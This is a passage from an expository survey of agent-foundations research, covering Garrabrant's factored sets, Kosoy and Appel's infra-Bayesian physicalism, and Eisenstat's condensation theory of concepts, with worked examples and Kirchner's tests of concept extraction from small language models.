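Partitions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common, and $X$ comes before $Y$ if everything in $X$'s history is also in $Y$'s. If the factors are color and number, color's history contains only color, while bleen's contains both factors, because both are needed to work out whether a symbol is bleen. Color therefore comes before bleen. If the factors are instead color and bleen, number comes after both.

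Data can help choose between these descriptions. Garrabrant proves that conditional orthogonality, a version of this relation for cases where some facts are already known, holds exactly when the partitions are conditionally independent under every probability distribution that the factored set allows. Suppose 60% of symbols are blue and, independently, 80% are zeros. Then 80% of the blue symbols are bleen but only 20% of the green ones are, so color and bleen can't both be factors. Number and bleen are also dependent. He can infer from such facts that color comes before bleen. He thinks this result is about concepts as well as time, because being more primitive seems to be part of what makes color a better concept than bleen. The natural abstraction hypothesis is also about which concepts reflect the world, but its criterion is information that appears in many places, whereas Garrabrant looks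 for parts that vary independently.

The method fails if both proportions are one half. Half of the blue symbols are then bleen, and so are half of the green ones, so every pair of partitions is independent and nothing favors color and number over the other pairs. Garrabrant concedes that the theory has no reasonable way to handle this case. He also doesn't know whether an algorithm can always determine which orderings follow from a list of independence facts. The main results cover only finite sets.

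### Observations and counterfactuals in factored sets

Garrabrant cites *Embedded Agency* and applies the theory to several of its problems, though he does not cite de Blanc. An agent's choice is a partition that groups worlds by what the agent does. In his definition, an agent *observes* an event if it can safely assume that the event has happened. This requires that the agent's choice can't affect whether the event happens and that, if the event doesn't happen, the choice can't affect anything the agent cares about.

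An agent can see something without observing it in Garrabrant's sense. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails has not observed it in Garrabrant's sense, because its choice also affects what it receives on heads. An agent that ignores heads will refuse to pay, although a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average. An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays. Garrabrant's definition makes explicit the assumption that leads other agents to refuse, which is that their choice on tails does not affect what they receive on heads.

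The theory also explains why some counterfactuals are clearer than others. Suppose the screen shows a blue 0. If the symbol had been green, it would have been a green 0, so Garrabrant calls color *counterfactable*. If it had been grue, it could have been a green 0 or a blue 1, because "grue" doesn't specify which factor changed. An ambiguous counterfactual can still be good enough if the agent cares only about things that are the same in both cases. But this does not solve MIRI's puzzle of the agent that takes five dollars instead of ten, because someone still has to decide which worlds to include for the action it does not take.

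Factored sets may also remove an apparent loop in time. An agent predicts the effects of an action before choosing it, so the effects seem to come both before and after the decision. Garrabrant suggests treating the prediction as a coarser version of the resulting world. The prediction can then come before the decision and the detailed effects after it.

Garrabrant proposes that an abstraction $Y$ is a good summary of $X$ if, once the agent knows $Y$, the rest of $X$ is orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. Unlike Wentworth's definition, which is based on distance, this one would keep information about the floor under the stove if the manufacturer wants that floor clean. But it only works if the agent's model already contains what the agent cares about, and an agent in an ontological crisis has no such model. Garrabrant calls his remarks on abstraction "very vague and rough".

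### Goals about computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel explicitly addressed MIRI's problem of naturalized induction. They present their theory as a new decision theory for agents that learn about the world they are part of, so they treat world-models and decisions together.

An *infra-Bayesian* hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result within the set. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's hypothesis gives only a range, 30% to 90%, for the probability that the kitchen door is open. If a clean kitchen is worth two points, the worst expected result of going there is 0.6 points. The vacuum cleaner is certain to earn one point in the bedroom, so it goes to the bedroom. Because such a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified, a small agent can hold one that is true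 but incomplete. This eases the realizability problem that Demski and Garrabrant described.

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, each hypothesis covers both the outputs of programs and the state of the physical universe. Hypotheses can use different ontologies for the physical state, so one may contain atoms and another quantum fields. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* determines, roughly, which programs the universe is running.

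The idea is that a universe runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. A calculator that shows 6 as the last digit of a long multiplication would have shown 4 if the answer had ended in 4, whereas a stone with a 6 painted on it would still have shown 6. The agent can make this comparison only if it treats the answer as open. This requires *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning that the agent assigns no single probability to each answer. With an ordinary probability distribution, the bridge transform would count almost every program as running. The agent needs the same uncertainty about its own future behavior for counterfactuals to make sense.

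A utility function can then refer to which programs the universe runs and what they output. The description of a program stays the same when an agent replaces atoms with fields in its model of physics, so a goal about programs needs no map like de Blanc's $\phi$. The agent can also locate itself by finding where its own code runs in the universe. This approach suits goals about minds, if minds are programs, but it helps less with the diamond maximizer, since a diamond isn't a program in any obvious sense.

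The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Under its *monotonicity principle*, an agent can't prefer that a program not run, so it could never judge a life of suffering to be worse than no life at all. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year later, Kosoy called the apparent conflict between this principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution Kosoy knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". Kosoy still considered the theory the best guess about naturalized induction, despite reporting little progress on its open problems.

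### Condensation

Eisenstat, who had earlier disproved Garrabrant's conjecture about counterfactuals, published *Condensation: a theory of concepts* in 2025. The theory describes the structure of world-models and does not include actions. Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with the example of an information desk. Clerks tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the only thing to minimize is the amount of text fetched.

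Ordinary compression minimizes the length of the whole archive, and the result is usually unreadable until someone unpacks all of it. Condensation favors archives in which clerks can answer typical questions from a small part of the text, a property that Demski calls "local relevance" in *Condensation and relevance* (2026). It also favors storing shared information once, so that, for example, one notebook on differential equations can help answer questions about both fluids and animal populations.

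Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives an example that is small enough to check by hand. A fair coin selects animals or tools as the topic. Each of three words is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", or else "hammer" or "saw". The table compares the information that the words contain with the number of bits a clerk would have to read:

| Words asked about | Information in the words | Each word stored separately | Topic stored once for all three | Topic stored for the last two only |
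|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First and second | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Second and third | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Storing the words separately repeats the topic in every word. If the topic's notebook covers only the last two words, the first word still needs its own copy of the topic. Only the arrangement with one topic notebook for all three words reaches the minimum for every question.

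In general, let $X_B$ be the answers to a set $B$ of questions, and let $Y_A$ be the latent variable, or notebook, whose tags are exactly the set $A$. The cost of answering $B$ is

$$\sigma(B)=\sum_{A\cap B\ne\varnothing}H(Y_A\mid Y_{\supsetneq A})\ \ge\ H(X_B)$$

where $Y_{\supsetneq A}$ stands for all the notebooks that have every tag in $A$ and at least one more. The clerk fetches these notebooks anyway, so their contents can shorten $Y_A$. A condensation is *perfect* if the cost equals $H(X_B)$ for every set of questions.

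Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, set out when this is possible. Any single answer that a latent variable contributes to must be enough to determine that variable, just as any one of the words reveals the topic. The latent variables must also form a network in which each variable influences only those whose tags are a proper subset of its own.

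### When two agents' concepts correspond

If two agents condense the same answers perfectly, their concepts correspond. Gillen and Chiang explain that, for any set of questions, all the notebooks whose tags include those questions contain, taken together, the same information for both agents, although the agents may divide it differently among the individual notebooks. If the condensations are imperfect, some information may have leaked into neighboring concepts. A more general theorem shows that, in this case, a slightly larger group of one agent's latent variables approximately determines a group of the other's.

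Eisenstat acknowledges that natural latents have a similar motivation to condensation. A condensation can contain many concepts, each shared by a different set of answers, while a natural latent is a single variable. A condensation also stores what is unique to each answer, which a natural latent leaves out. Gillen and Chiang prove that any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation gives a weaker type of natural latent for any group of answers. This latent can be recovered from all but one of the answers, though not necessarily from a single answer. The basic agreement theorem for condensation assumes more about the agents than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does. It requires both agents to condense perfectly, while theirs requires a natural latent from one agent and only a mediator from the other.

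Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. He would prefer to explain how agents come to share concepts without assuming this. But Demski observes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect that preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables.

The theory makes an important assumption about an agent that changes its world-model, which is that its questions stay the same. Demski suggests that these questions can be about concepts we already believe in, and that the new latent variables need not be definable in terms of those concepts. The vacuum cleaner could therefore keep the question "Is the kitchen clean?" and reorganize everything else it knows. However, the new model must already define the answer, and the vacuum cleaner's cloud of surface points does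 not. The theory therefore assumes the part of the translation that de Blanc tried to supply.

Some data, such as the colored symbol from factored sets, have no good condensation. If color and number are decided by independent fair coins, the answers to any two of the three questions about color, number and bleen share no information, but together they determine the third. The three answers therefore contain two bits in total. A perfect condensation would need three separate one-bit notebooks, and visitors would have to fetch three bits to read them all, so there isn't one. Demski lists further limitations. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, and the rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. If visitors asked only one question at a time, they would fetch the fewest bits if each answer were written out separately, without any shared concepts.

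In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for conditions that more realistic data could meet. Under *almost perfect condensation*, two agents' latent variables should match one to one if those variables contribute to sufficiently different sets of answers. Without this separation, each of one agent's latent variables still depends on only a few of the other's. In a picture of a tree, for example, one latent variable may describe the whole tree and another a branch. If the branch covers so much of the picture that nobody could infer the tree's shape without seeing the branch, the two variables may not be separate enough for a one-to-one match. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples and does not yet know how widely the theorems apply.

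Kirchner used the effort needed to answer questions to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, including a sparse autoencoder, which finds many features that are each rarely active, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the model's internal activity varies most. The autoencoder did better on the openings of children's stories and on artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, where it came 86% of the way to the best possible score.

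Principal component analysis did better than the autoencoder when the model had to recognize which of 50 words it had seen earlier. Each method could use four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder's top features each identified a single word, and four such features contain at most about 0.56 bits of information. The features from principal component analysis were each active for about a fifth of the words, so four of them can contain up to 2.9 bits. These results show that the measure can distinguish between methods, but Kirchner has not tested whether good condensations agree. He proposes training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts for the same sets of words.
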